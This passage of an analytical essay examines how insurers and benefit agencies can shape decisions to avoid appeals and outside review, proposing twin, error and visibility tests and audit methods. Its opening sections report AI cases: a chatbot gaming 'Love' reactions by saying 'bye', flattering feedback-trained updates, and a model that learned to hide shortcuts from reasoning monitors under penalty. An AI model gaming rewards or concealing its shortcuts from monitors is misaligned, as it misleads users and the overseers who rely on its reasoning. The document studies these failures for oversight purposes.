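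Meta observed this kind of side effect with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of its chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can add to a message. Users had added hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts than the ordinary chatbot. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell.

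In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get a heart. The chatbot learned to say "bye" to get hearts, even though saying goodbye doesn't make an answer any better. A system that decides cases could make a similar mistake by closing cases quickly because quickly closed cases are rarely reversed on appeal. Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving hearts less weight. That version said "bye" in 2.0% of messages, without repeating it pointlessly, and received 9.7% more hearts.

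*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots for public use, concludes that models that predict user reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward. One reason closely resembles the clinic example. The balance of good and bad ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the quality of the answer. The developers still used these models, alongside other scores, to help rank possible answers.

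In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, among other changes, and thought the changes together might have caused the problem. OpenAI believed they had weakened its main reward signal, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Because several things changed at once, this case is weaker evidence about user ratings than Meta's controlled comparison.

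### Penalizing the evidence of a shortcut

A penalty can also teach a model to hide a problem without fixing it. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for shortcuts, such as code that passes a test without doing the job. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which the penalty for shortcuts also applied to this reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

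During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who looked only at the reasoning could have concluded that the system was taking fewer shortcuts.

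In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was not part of training for any model that Google released.

Penalties like this don't always have a visible effect. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let some of its scoring programs read models' reasoning during training, and concluded that this probably did little harm. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For one model, only 1.5% of training attempts involved the affected scoring program, and OpenAI's measure of how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern, but warned that it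 could miss rare effects, such as a model learning not to mention a harmful goal.

The two cases may differ because the penalty affected training more strongly in one than in the other. Similarly, a claims system may learn very little from a small appeal penalty that rarely applies, while one that dominates its score could change its behaviour considerably.

### How far this applies to claims and benefits

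None of these experiments involved an insurance claim or a benefit decision. Most claims and benefit models learn from a fixed set of old cases, as CVS's approval model did, and their owners retrain them periodically. The models don't receive a reward each time someone accepts or appeals a decision. Institutions publish little about what they retrain these models on, so it's hard to say how many could develop the problems described here.

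Periodic retraining wouldn't prevent these problems by itself. Williams and colleagues also trained their chatbots in separate rounds, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A claims system would learn more slowly, because appeals take weeks or months while a chatbot user can react in seconds, but it would still have plenty of data. At the rates given earlier, patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024. That is more than one refusal in nine, whereas Meta's users put a heart on about one message in a thousand.

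More importantly, a model that only estimates whether a denial would be reversed can't write a vague letter or delay a notice. It can affect the number of appeals only by influencing whose claims the institution denies, as in the clinic example. An insurer could cause that problem without reinforcement learning, through an ordinary prediction model and careless record-keeping.

The chatbot experiments are more relevant to software that writes to claimants, answers their questions or negotiates with them. To learn the same tactics in the same way, this software would have to be rewarded in training for avoiding appeals or reversals. None of the insurers, platforms or agencies discussed earlier is known to have trained software this way.

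Language models may also carry over habits from earlier training. The paper *why do models task game* studies models that exploit flaws in a task instead of doing what the user wanted. DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected whether it did this. The experiments didn't test claims systems, but one built on such a model might handle a case differently if it was told in its instructions that nobody would review the decision, even if the insurer had never trained it on appeals.

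People can also produce the same result without software that learns. An insurer might try two denial letters and keep the one that leads to fewer appeals. This selects the letter much as reinforcement learning would, and the insurer's staff may not realise why it works. A manager who sees the appeal rate fall from 20% to 8% could sincerely believe that patients now understand their denials better.

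## When does anticipating challenges become optimizing against oversight?

A manager who sees the appeal rate fall from 20% to 8% can't tell from that alone whether the institution is making fewer mistakes or making them where reviewers won't find them. Oversight works only if people outside the decision system learn of its errors. An institution optimizes against oversight when it chooses its decisions, payments or letters because they keep those people from learning of errors.

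### Three uses of a forecast

Suppose an insurer has drafted 1,000 denials, 300 of which are wrongful. If it sends them all, 100 of those 300 patients will appeal and win, and the other 200 will give up. The insurer has one model that estimates how likely a denial is to be overturned on appeal and another that estimates how likely the patient is to appeal.

In corrective use, the insurer rechecks the drafts that a reviewer would probably reverse, whoever the patient is. If this catches 60% of the mistakes, 180 patients get their treatment, including 120 who would never have appealed.

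Under selective correction, the insurer rechecks a doubtful draft only if it also expects the patient to appeal. It now catches 60 mistakes, and the 200 patients who would give up rather than appeal get nothing.

In the evasive case, the insurer corrects the same 60 mistakes, then recovers the money by refusing 60 valid claims from other patients its model predicts won't object.

| Use of the forecast | Wrongful denials sent | Reversed on appeal | Left in place | Share that reach a reviewer |
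|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Corrective | 120 | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Selective | 240 | 40 | 200 | 17% |
| Evasive | 300 | 40 | 260 | 13% |

Reversals fall from 100 to 40 in all three cases, so a regulator who sees only the appeal statistics can't tell them apart.

Selective correction leaves every patient at least as well off as before. But it makes the appeals record misleading, because reversals fall by 60% while the number of wrongful denials left in place doesn't fall.

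### Three tests

The twin test compares two people, like Ruth and Daniel, whose cases have equal merit but who differ in how likely they are to appeal. If they get different decisions, the forecast or something correlated with it is affecting the outcome. The decision must include the amount, the wait and the wording of the letter. A difference doesn't prove evasion, since an insurer might recheck Daniel's file first because he is unlikely to appeal.

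The error test separates these cases by counting wrongful denials, including unchallenged ones. Rechecking Daniel's file reduces that count, while moving denials from Ruth to Daniel doesn't.

The number of appeals is a poor substitute for this count. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) describes an experiment with two methods of assigning school places. Under one set of rules, an appeal could succeed only if the method had violated the participant's priority for a school. The first method never violated priorities, yet participants appealed in 67% of the rounds in which they could. With the second method, which often violated them, participants appealed in 82%. But over ten rounds, participants filed six or seven appeals each under the first method and about four under the second, so judging by the number of appeals would have made the first method seem more error-prone.

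The visibility test is whether the reviewing body would still see the errors it exists to find. In the example, reviewers see fewer wrongful denials after corrective use only because there are fewer, and they still see a third of them. Selective correction halves that share. The test also covers errors of method, because an agency can correct every case it loses and still keep its method from reaching any body that could rule on it.

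An error can go unnoticed at several points. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that a person who wants to challenge an algorithm's decision needs an explanation, access to the evidence, somewhere to take the case, clear standards for deciding it and a remedy that works. Each stage depends on the ones before it, so a failure at any of them blocks the challenge. The paper argues that research and regulation concentrate on explanations and neglect the rest. A platform could explain every removal perfectly and still fail the visibility test by never sending the disputed posts to the outside body.

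### The twin test as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and which include a decision and a payoff. A simple diagram for an insurance claim has these arrows:

- merits → decision
- forecast → decision
- merits → challenge
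- decision → challenge
- decision → payoff
- challenge → payoff

"Challenge" covers both whether the person objects and whether they win. The diagram has no arrow from the forecast to the challenge because a prediction doesn't cause an appeal by itself. The forecast is informative because the person's circumstances, such as income or illness, affect both the forecast and the challenge.

Write *D*(*m*, *f*) for the decision in a case with merits *m* when the forecast is *f*. The system passes the twin test if:

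***D*(*m*, *f*) = *D*(*m*, *f*′) for all merits *m* and all forecasts *f* and *f*′**

In principle, an auditor can check whether the forecast affects the decision by changing only the forecast in the file. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a system "responds" to a variable if changing the variable can change the decision. A response incentive exists if every best-scoring system would respond to the variable.

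A system can respond to a factor that isn't among its inputs if other inputs are correlated with it. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school applicants attended, and the school affects their grades, so the most accurate predictor responds to race through the school. An insurer's model could similarly respond to how likely a customer is to appeal through age or postcode. An auditor who changed the appeal forecast by hand would then find no effect on the decision, and would have to vary those details too.

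### What it means to have an incentive to control challenges

Responding to a forecast is different from trying to change what happens. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by imagining that a system could choose how its decision affects one variable, separately from the decision's other effects. If that choice would change the system's expected payoff, the system has an incentive to control the variable.

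The vague denial letter, for example, refuses the same treatment as the clear letter and costs the same to send, so any gain from it must come through its effect on challenges. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows in the diagram runs from its decision through that variable to its payoff. Here the path is decision → challenge → payoff. The diagram shows that an incentive can exist but not how strong it is.

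Removing either arrow in the path removes the incentive. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may learn to shift users' opinions, because users with more extreme opinions can be easier to predict. Its designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. Changing users' opinions would then not increase its reward, but it would still have a reason to show them posts they like.

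An insurer could cut the arrow from challenge to payoff by scoring its software on whether a competent reviewer would reverse each denial, regardless of whether anyone appeals. With the $16,000 claims from earlier, and leaving out the cost of handling appeals, the software's expected score for a denial would be:

**$16,000 − 95% × $21,000 = −$3,950**

This is the same for both patients, so the software would approve both claims, whereas under the original formula denying Daniel's claim gained $14,978. A vague letter would no longer improve the score. If the software already had all the information relevant to the merits, the forecast would also become useless to it.

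Hiding the forecast from the software achieves less. The software could no longer use the forecast to single out Daniel, but its decisions would still affect its reward through the challenges they prompt, so it could still learn to send everyone the vague letter.

Changing how the software is scored removes its incentive to make wrongful denials that nobody contests, but managers still have that incentive because each such denial saves the company money.

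*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to train systems to ignore any benefit that comes through a protected variable. In its simplest example, an agent going to get an ice cream can take the long way round or push someone into a river to open a shortcut. If the agent is scored as though the person were still on the path, it gains nothing by pushing them, so it takes the long way. But even a system with no incentive to prevent challenges may do so by accident.

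The method was less effective in a simulation of content recommendation, where it slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, software that an insurer rewards for short letters might leave out the list of missing documents, which would discourage appeals. The error and visibility tests could still catch this, since neither depends on why the letter is vague.

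### Does it matter whether anyone intended it?

An institution that fails these tests may reply that nobody meant to avoid scrutiny. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to software as well as people. Roughly, someone intended an outcome if guaranteeing it in advance would have made a different action just as good for them. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

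An auditor could test software that writes vague denial letters by telling it that the patient won't appeal, whatever the letter says. If the software then writes a clear letter, it was probably being vague to prevent an appeal. If it keeps writing vaguely, the result is harder to interpret, because the software may have no reason to change.

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By their definition, this change showed that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get him help.

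The method can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the remark made the request look more dangerous. Claims software might likewise interpret "the patient won't appeal" to mean that the patient has died.

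The definition covers only outcomes that someone wants. The law also recognizes indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone wants. An insurer that picks a vague letter by accident has neither kind of intent. If it learns that the letter stops patients with valid claims from appealing and keeps using it, it can no longer claim that the effect is accidental.

Intent matters much less for judging whether oversight is working than it does when a court or regulator decides whom to blame and how severely. In the example, the 260 wrongful denials left in place do the same harm whether a manager planned them or a model produced them by accident.

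### Judges also try to avoid reversal

Courts depend on judges anticipating appeals. Reavley and Killian (2016) argue in *Against the Rule of Judges* that judges should decide cases the way someone who knew the evidence and precedent would expect. A trial judge who follows precedent to avoid reversal applies the same law whether or not the losing party can afford to appeal. This passes the twin test and reduces errors in cases that nobody appeals.

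Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, treats this anticipation as the main benefit of appeals. His model also shows why forecasts about individuals are different. In its simplest version, the decision-maker knows exactly when a person would appeal and moves only close enough to the right decision to prevent the appeal.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are each owed $20,000, and the insurer would rather pay nothing. Appealing would cost Ruth the equivalent of $1,000 in time and trouble, and Daniel $12,000 because he is so ill. The insurer pays Ruth $19,000 and Daniel $8,000, and neither would gain by appealing. Since neither appeals, even an enormous penalty for reversals has no effect.

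Now suppose the insurer knows that half its claimants are like Ruth and half are like Daniel, but can't tell which is which. If it pays everyone $8,000, the half who are like Ruth will appeal and get the full $20,000. The average cost per claim is then $14,000 plus half of any penalty for a reversal. Paying everyone $19,000 prevents all appeals and becomes cheaper once the penalty exceeds $10,000. Daniel then gets $19,000 because the insurer can't tell him from claimants like Ruth.

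Shavell proves a more general version of this. When decision-makers are unsure who will appeal, the threat of an appeal influences every decision, and a higher penalty for being overturned brings decisions closer to the right one. Accurately forecasting whether each person will appeal removes that protection from the people who find it hardest to do so.

Judges sometimes protect their decisions in less admirable ways. In *The Strategy of Judging*, Smith and Tiller (2002) used federal court rulings on the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1981 to 1993 to test whether judges choose legal grounds that are harder to reverse when a ruling suits their policy preferences. They concluded that strategic considerations influence the choice. In *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, Smith (2014) argues that judges are freer to follow their preferences in disputes about facts, because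 higher courts are less likely to review those disputes. But Hubert notes that researchers have found little evidence of trial judges defying the law.

A judge who chooses the grounds for a ruling to escape review is doing much the same thing as an insurer that cites an administrative reason to avoid an outside reviewer. The practice isn't harmless just because judges do it too.

### Scarce reviewers and persistent appellants

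An institution that can't recheck every decision should check Daniel's file before Ruth's, even though it may want to start with the cases that would hurt it most on appeal. Ruth's appeal would probably fix the mistake anyway. Daniel has a 5% chance of appealing and Ruth has a 90% chance, so an hour spent on his file is more than nine times as likely to correct a mistake that would otherwise stand. Ruth's file still deserves some attention, since winning an appeal takes time and she may need treatment now.

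Outside reviewers have to choose their cases too. In Shavell's model, the savings from letting an appeals court turn down cases can outweigh the losses, but doing so also weakens the threat of an appeal. In one of his examples, the right decision is 10, and the decision-maker's choice falls from 8 to about 6.5 when the court can refuse to hear appeals.

A better reason to pay attention to likely appellants is that they may have stronger cases, since patients know things that aren't in the file. Shavell (2010), in *Design of the Appeals Process*, argues that appellants should choose whether and how to appeal because the best route depends on their chance of success. In the school experiment, participants appealed more often under the method that produced valid claims (82% versus 67%), but the gap suggests that an appeal was only weak evidence of merit.

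*A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, a reply to a paper by Shavell, expresses doubt that weak appeals cost much more to bring than strong ones. If they don't, the cost of appealing won't deter many people with weak cases. The reply also reports Shavell's view that the rules should stop judges from treating the decision to appeal as evidence.

An appeal may reveal new information, but a forecast of one is based only on what the institution already has on record. If a specialist's involvement suggests a stronger case, the insurer should count it when estimating the merits. After that, how likely the patient is to appeal should not affect the decision.

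### Repeat players and the case against settlement

Institutions also defend early concessions by arguing that both sides gain. The patient gets treatment sooner, and the insurer saves the cost of a dispute. The legal scholars Marc Galanter and Owen Fiss explain why concessions can benefit both sides in each case and still damage oversight.

Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "haves" come out ahead* divides litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. One-shotters care mainly about the result of a single case, but repeat players also care about the rule that will govern their future cases, so they can settle the cases likely to produce a bad rule and fight those likely to produce a good one. Over time, published rulings come to favour repeat players, even if every settlement was fair. An insurer or agency that can accurately estimate how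 likely a decision is to be overturned could choose more precisely which cases to settle and which to fight.

*A Classic at 25*, a later assessment, argues that doing well in court explains rather little of the power of the "haves". That is a fair criticism of a theory about courtrooms, but it makes the problem here look larger, because an insurer gains most from patients who never appeal, and a study of who wins in court would not include them.

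In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) argues that settlement is not generally preferable to judgment. One of his concerns is that a poorer claimant may accept a low offer because they need the money now or can't judge what the case is worth. K was in a similar position, with an hour to answer the British benefits department's telephone offer. Fiss also thinks that courts, besides ending disputes, interpret the values in statutes and constitutions, and that a settled case gives them no opportunity to do so.

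Later writers have objected to treating all settlements alike. *Three Things To Be Against* (2009) argues that many of the issues Fiss raised need a more nuanced treatment, and Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, defend settlement as a source of public benefits. K's court case supports them to some extent, because the department agreed to change its guidance for everyone even though the case settled without a ruling. A settlement like that passes the visibility test because it exposes and corrects the faulty practice, while one that pays a single person and leaves the practice hidden fails it.

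In Shavell's model, allowing settlements doesn't weaken the threat of an appeal, but the model assumes a decision-maker who is separate from the two sides and dislikes a settlement as much as a reversal. An insurer makes the decision and also negotiates the settlement, so it can refuse Ruth's claim and concede as soon as she appeals.

### Applying the tests

Robodebt fails the visibility test most clearly. The department dropped debts one at a time, and one official recommended against an appeal because it would expose the averaging method. The department therefore avoided oversight without predicting who would object.

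Meta's cross-check lists are an example of selective correction. They fail the twin test by design, because two identical posts could get different levels of review depending on who posted them.

Social Security's Insight software appears to pass the twin test, because it examines the written decision and not the claimant's likely reaction. There isn't enough evidence to apply the error test, because hearing offices didn't record whether staff responded to a flag by correcting the denial or only rewording it.

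The UnitedHealthcare workgroup can't be classified, because there is no evidence that its proposed model ever affected a decision. To distinguish corrective use from selective correction, we would need to know whether the company also planned to look for mistakes among patients unlikely to appeal.

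## How can an auditor detect it?

An auditor who suspects evasive use has to find mistakes that nobody appealed, which appeal records don't contain. The most reliable method is to recheck a random sample of denials. An auditor can also compare groups of people, test the system with matching files, or study the model and the documents behind it. The results of these other methods are easier to misread, and some can suggest evasion at an institution that treats everyone alike.

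### Reviewing a random sample again

The auditor lists every denial from a given period that nobody appealed before the deadline, then draws cases at random, because files that look suspicious or led to complaints would reveal little about the rest. Reviewers then decide each case afresh. They need the full file, including any evidence the institution failed to ask for, but they shouldn't see the person's name, the original decision or any sign of a lawyer. The auditor also mixes in some approved requests so that reviewers don't assume every file is a denial.

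If reviewers find that 10% of 400 denials were wrongful, the true rate probably lies within 3 points of that. With 50 denials, the margin would be about 8 points. The main obstacle is access, because the institution has to hand over complete files, usually to a regulator or a court.

The inspector general of the US health department did a similar review of Medicare Advantage, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It covered a random sample of 250 refused requests for advance approval and 250 refused requests for payment, all from one week in June 2019. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's rules, and doctors examined the cases that depended on medical need. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's rules, as did 18% of the refused requests for payment.

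Between 2014 and 2016, insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed. Applying that rate to all refusals of advance approval would give a wrongful share almost six times the 13% that reviewers found. But 13% is probably too low, because the reviewers relied on records that the insurers supplied, while a patient who appeals can send new evidence.

Appeals seem to have corrected fewer than half of these mistakes. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million requests for advance approval and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, or about 6%. If 13% of refusals were wrongful, at least 7% were wrongful and never reversed. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different years and the 13% has a margin of error of several percentage points.

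During the review, some insurers reversed a denial after the inspector general asked for the file. One of them found a software fault that might have affected 163 other payments. Because an institution can correct the sampled cases and appear to make no mistakes, an auditor has to record each decision as it stood before the request.

Reviewers and insurers may also disagree about the rules. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first, a step Medicare's rules don't require. The inspector general couldn't tell whether CMS would allow insurers to add such a condition. An auditor should count these cases separately from cases where someone overlooked a document.

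### What regular reviews of benefit decisions find

Two American benefit programmes, one of them unemployment insurance, review refusals every year. Each state draws a random sample of denied unemployment claims every week. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) requires at least 150 cases a year for each of three kinds of denial: those based on whether the worker had earned enough, on how the job ended, and on whether the worker met other conditions, such as looking for work. The investigators can interview people and collect new evidence, so they may find mistakes that aren't evident from the original file.

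*Workers Denied* (O’Rourke, 2025) reports that, over about ten years, between 9% and 19% of all denials were improper. In 2023, the latest year analyzed, the national rate for denials over low earnings was 11.3%, compared with 25.6% in California and 34.8% in Georgia.

In SNAP, the US food assistance program, reviewers check cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives an error rate of 44.5% for the 2023 fiscal year. That figure includes faulty notices and procedures; the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. The Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives an overall rate of 43.8% for 2024, with state rates ranging from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia.

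| Decisions reviewed | Share with an error |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, refusals of advance approval, June 2019 | 13% |
| Medicare Advantage, refusals of payment, June 2019 | 18% |
| Unemployment insurance, denials over low earnings, 2023 | 11.3% |
| SNAP, wrong decisions to refuse, end or suspend benefits, 2023 | 17% |
| SNAP, any error in the decision, notice or procedure, 2024 | 43.8% |

The error rate an auditor finds depends heavily on what counts as an error. Investigators found errors in 97% of California's denials over low earnings, but in nearly three-quarters of those errors, the state had mishandled a rule about counting more recent wages and the worker still didn't qualify.

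SNAP's procedural checks are also useful because a bad notice can stop someone from appealing. In 2023, states sent no notice in 7% of the cases and sent it late in another 4%. In 15%, the notice was not specific, clear or understandable. An auditor who recorded only whether the decision was right would miss these failures.

Random reviews can also show where the mistakes come from. In 7% of unemployment denials over low earnings nationwide, the agency had recalculated the worker's wages without considering an alternative period. Of those denials, 56% were improper, and they accounted for more than a third of all the improper ones. O'Rourke suggests that recalculated cases may be harder because the wage records are incomplete or wrong. An agency could find such a group and fix its process without waiting for anyone to appeal.

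The unemployment reviews also measure how many mistakes get corrected. Alongside the improper denial rate, the Department of Labor reports an adjusted rate, which leaves out mistakes that the agency fixed or an appeal reversed before the review ended. If a state's rates were 12% and 11%, eleven of every twelve improper denials would still have been in place at that point. This share is close to what an auditor needs for the visibility test, although some workers might win an appeal later.

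These programmes have weaknesses too. States investigate their own decisions, although they use a separate unit to do it. The investigators check only the agency's reason for refusing a claim, so a worker wrongly refused over earnings might still have been ineligible for another reason. The samples are also small. In a specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor, a rate near 12% from about 130 reviewed cases has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way.

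Breaking the results down further makes them less reliable. NCDHHS's *FNS Case and Procedural Error Rates (FY 26)* reports errors in 77 of 252 North Carolina SNAP cases from October 2025 to January 2026. One county's error rate was 60%, but reviewers had checked only five of its cases.

### Comparing people who are likely and unlikely to appeal

If an institution uses forecasts to avoid appeals, wrongful denials should be more common among people it doesn't expect to appeal. An auditor can estimate how likely each person was to appeal from past records, or use the institution's own forecast if it has one. The auditor can then review denials of people who were likely to appeal and people who weren't, and compare how often they were wrong. An overall error rate would hide this difference because it combines the two groups.

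Suppose reviewers examine 400 denials from each group. They find that 30% were wrongful in the low-propensity group and 10% in the high-propensity group, a gap of 20 points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary between random samples, is:

**√(0.3 × 0.7 / 400 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points**

The true gap is probably between about 15 and 25 points, which is two standard errors either side of 20. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap. With only 50 denials in each group, the range would be about 5 to 35 points.

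For this comparison, both samples must include appealed denials. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 denials are wrongful in both groups, and nobody in the low-propensity group appeals. People in the other group appeal 240 of their wrongful denials and 160 of their sound ones. That leaves 600 unappealed denials, of which 60 are wrongful. An auditor who looked only at unappealed denials would find that 30% were wrongful in the low-propensity group and 10% in the other, even though the insurer had treated both groups equally.

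### When a neutral rule produces the same gap

Even properly drawn samples can mislead an auditor if the two groups make different kinds of requests. Suppose blinded reviewers give each request a merit score, the probability that it should succeed. Hopeless requests score 0%, doubtful ones 40% and strong ones 90%. An insurer refuses every request that scores below 50%, whoever makes it.

People who readily appeal may also be more willing to make requests that are unlikely to be approved. If 300 of their 400 denied requests are hopeless and 100 are doubtful, and 40% of the doubtful ones should have been approved, about 40 denials will be wrongful, or 10%. If the proportions are reversed for people who rarely appeal, about 120 of their 400 denials will be wrongful, or 30%. The 20-point gap appears even though the system applies the same rule to both groups.

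Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The average for each group includes cases far from the cut-off, so it can differ between groups even when the cut-off is the same. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this can mislead researchers in practice as well as in theory.

An auditor can compare how often the insurer denies requests with equal merit scores from people who are likely to appeal and people who are not. To do this, the auditor has to sample approved requests as well as denials. The table compares a neutral insurer with one that is stricter towards people who are unlikely to appeal.

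| Merit score | Neutral insurer denies, both groups | Stricter insurer denies, likely to appeal | Stricter insurer denies, unlikely to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If each group sends the stricter insurer 360 hopeless, 300 doubtful and 650 strong requests, its wrongful-denial rates will also be 30% and 10%. Only the comparison at equal scores distinguishes the stricter insurer from the neutral one.

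In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) developed a statistical version of this comparison. They estimate the relevant outcome, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan, from all the available information. They then compare decisions about people with similar estimates, adjusting for nothing else. Finally, they check how strongly an unrecorded fact would have to affect the results to explain the remaining gap.

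Adjusting for too much can hide a real difference. If polished paperwork mainly shows that a hospital has staff to file appeals, adjusting for how polished each request was removes the effect the auditor is looking for. An insurer might still argue for that adjustment because it makes the gap disappear. When Jung and colleagues applied their method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, they found larger racial gaps in searches than a standard analysis did.

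This method needs a good estimate of each request's merit. Past appeals can't provide one for people who never appealed, so blinded reviewers would have to score enough requests to supply it. Even then, the reviewers might not know something important that a doctor told the insurer by phone.

A simpler check compares only the groups' denial rates and wrongful-denial rates. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove a result for decisions such as lending. Applied to denials, it means that if a particular assumption holds, a group for which both rates are higher must be facing a stricter standard. At the stricter insurer in the table, both rates are higher for people unlikely to appeal, who have 60% of their requests denied, compared with 37% for the others.

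The assumption is that, as the merit of requests rises, the share that comes from one group either only rises or only falls. If it holds, a group whose denied requests are stronger only because all its requests tend to be stronger will also be denied less often. The two figures will then conflict, so the auditor won't wrongly conclude the insurer was stricter with that group. Gaebler and Goel found the assumption approximately true in data on lending, legal education, bail and policing. An auditor would have to check it again for insurance claims, where it could fail if people who rarely appeal make fewer hopeless requests and also fewer very strong ones.

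A gap at equal merit shows that the institution treats people differently, but not why. Staff may simply find well-organised files easier to approve.

### Submitting matching files

An auditor can run the twin test directly by submitting the same file twice, with one sign of a likely challenge added to one copy. A good choice is a short letter from a lawyer saying only that she represents the patient, because a letter that argued the case or added evidence would also change the merits.

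Suppose an auditor tests 200 pairs and the insurer makes the same decision for both copies in 176 of them. In 22 of the other pairs, it approves only the copy with the letter, and in the last two, only the copy without it. If the letter had no effect, these 24 pairs should split about evenly, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 1 in 28,000.

The auditor should compare amounts, waiting times and notices as well as approvals. An insurer might refuse both copies of a claim but name the missing document only in the copy that involves a lawyer.

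This method works best on a test copy of the software, which can process thousands of pairs without affecting real patients. Testing human staff is harder because they may recognise a file they have already seen. An outsider who submitted invented claims to a real insurer could be accused of fraud, so a regulator or the insurer would normally have to arrange the test.

If the results are the same for every pair, the auditor has ruled out only the signs that the files contained. The software might ignore lawyers' letters but look up previous appeals in another database, where an invented patient would have no history. It might also respond to a combination, such as age and postcode, that the auditor never varied.

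A difference isn't necessarily a bad sign, since an honest insurer might check the copies without the letter more carefully and approve more of them. An insurer that wrongly refuses every request would also pass the test, so matching files can't replace a random review.

### Examining the model

An auditor with access to the model can check what information it uses, what outcome it learned to predict and what its training rewarded. The obvious input to look for is appeal history, including how often a doctor's office resubmits requests. The outcome matters just as much, because training on reversals can mislead a model even if its inputs contain nothing about appeals, as in the earlier clinic example.

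The auditor can then rerun the model without the suspicious inputs. Blanking an input in the existing model shows how its current decisions depend on that input. Retraining the model without the input shows what the institution could have decided using only the other data.

Suppose the auditor reruns 10,000 old requests without appeal history and 300 decisions change. In 270 of them, the model had denied someone who was unlikely to appeal and would now approve the request. Reviewers can focus on these 300 cases to find out which decision was right in each. If most of the original denials were sound, appeal history may have been a proxy for a real medical difference.

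If nothing changes, the model may still be using the same information through a proxy, such as the clinic's name. The auditor can test for this by training a separate model to predict appeals from the remaining inputs. If that model predicts appeals well, the information is still available, and the auditor can then check whether the claims model is harsher on people predicted to be unlikely to appeal than on others with the same merit scores.

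Removing every possible proxy would make the model worse, because many of these inputs are also relevant to the decision. A postcode may help to predict who will give up, but it may also show that no suitable clinic is nearby. Jung and colleagues instead let information count only as far as it helps to predict the outcome that should matter.

The auditor should also look for useful information that the model leaves out. Gaebler and Goel give the example of redlining, in which American lenders ignored important evidence of individual borrowers' creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities. A claims model could similarly deny strong requests from small clinics if it ignored the doctor's notes and relied on how complete the form was.

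This kind of audit requires the code, the training data and the ability to run the system, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Even the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit didn't get the software's code or data. An audit of the model can also miss what staff do with a neutral score, such as applying different cut-offs to different customers.

### Watching what happens when appeals become easier or harder

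A sudden change in how easily people can appeal creates a natural experiment. If an insurer decides requests on their merits, its first decisions shouldn't change much. If it takes the chance of an appeal into account, it should become more generous when appealing gets easier and stricter when appealing gets harder.

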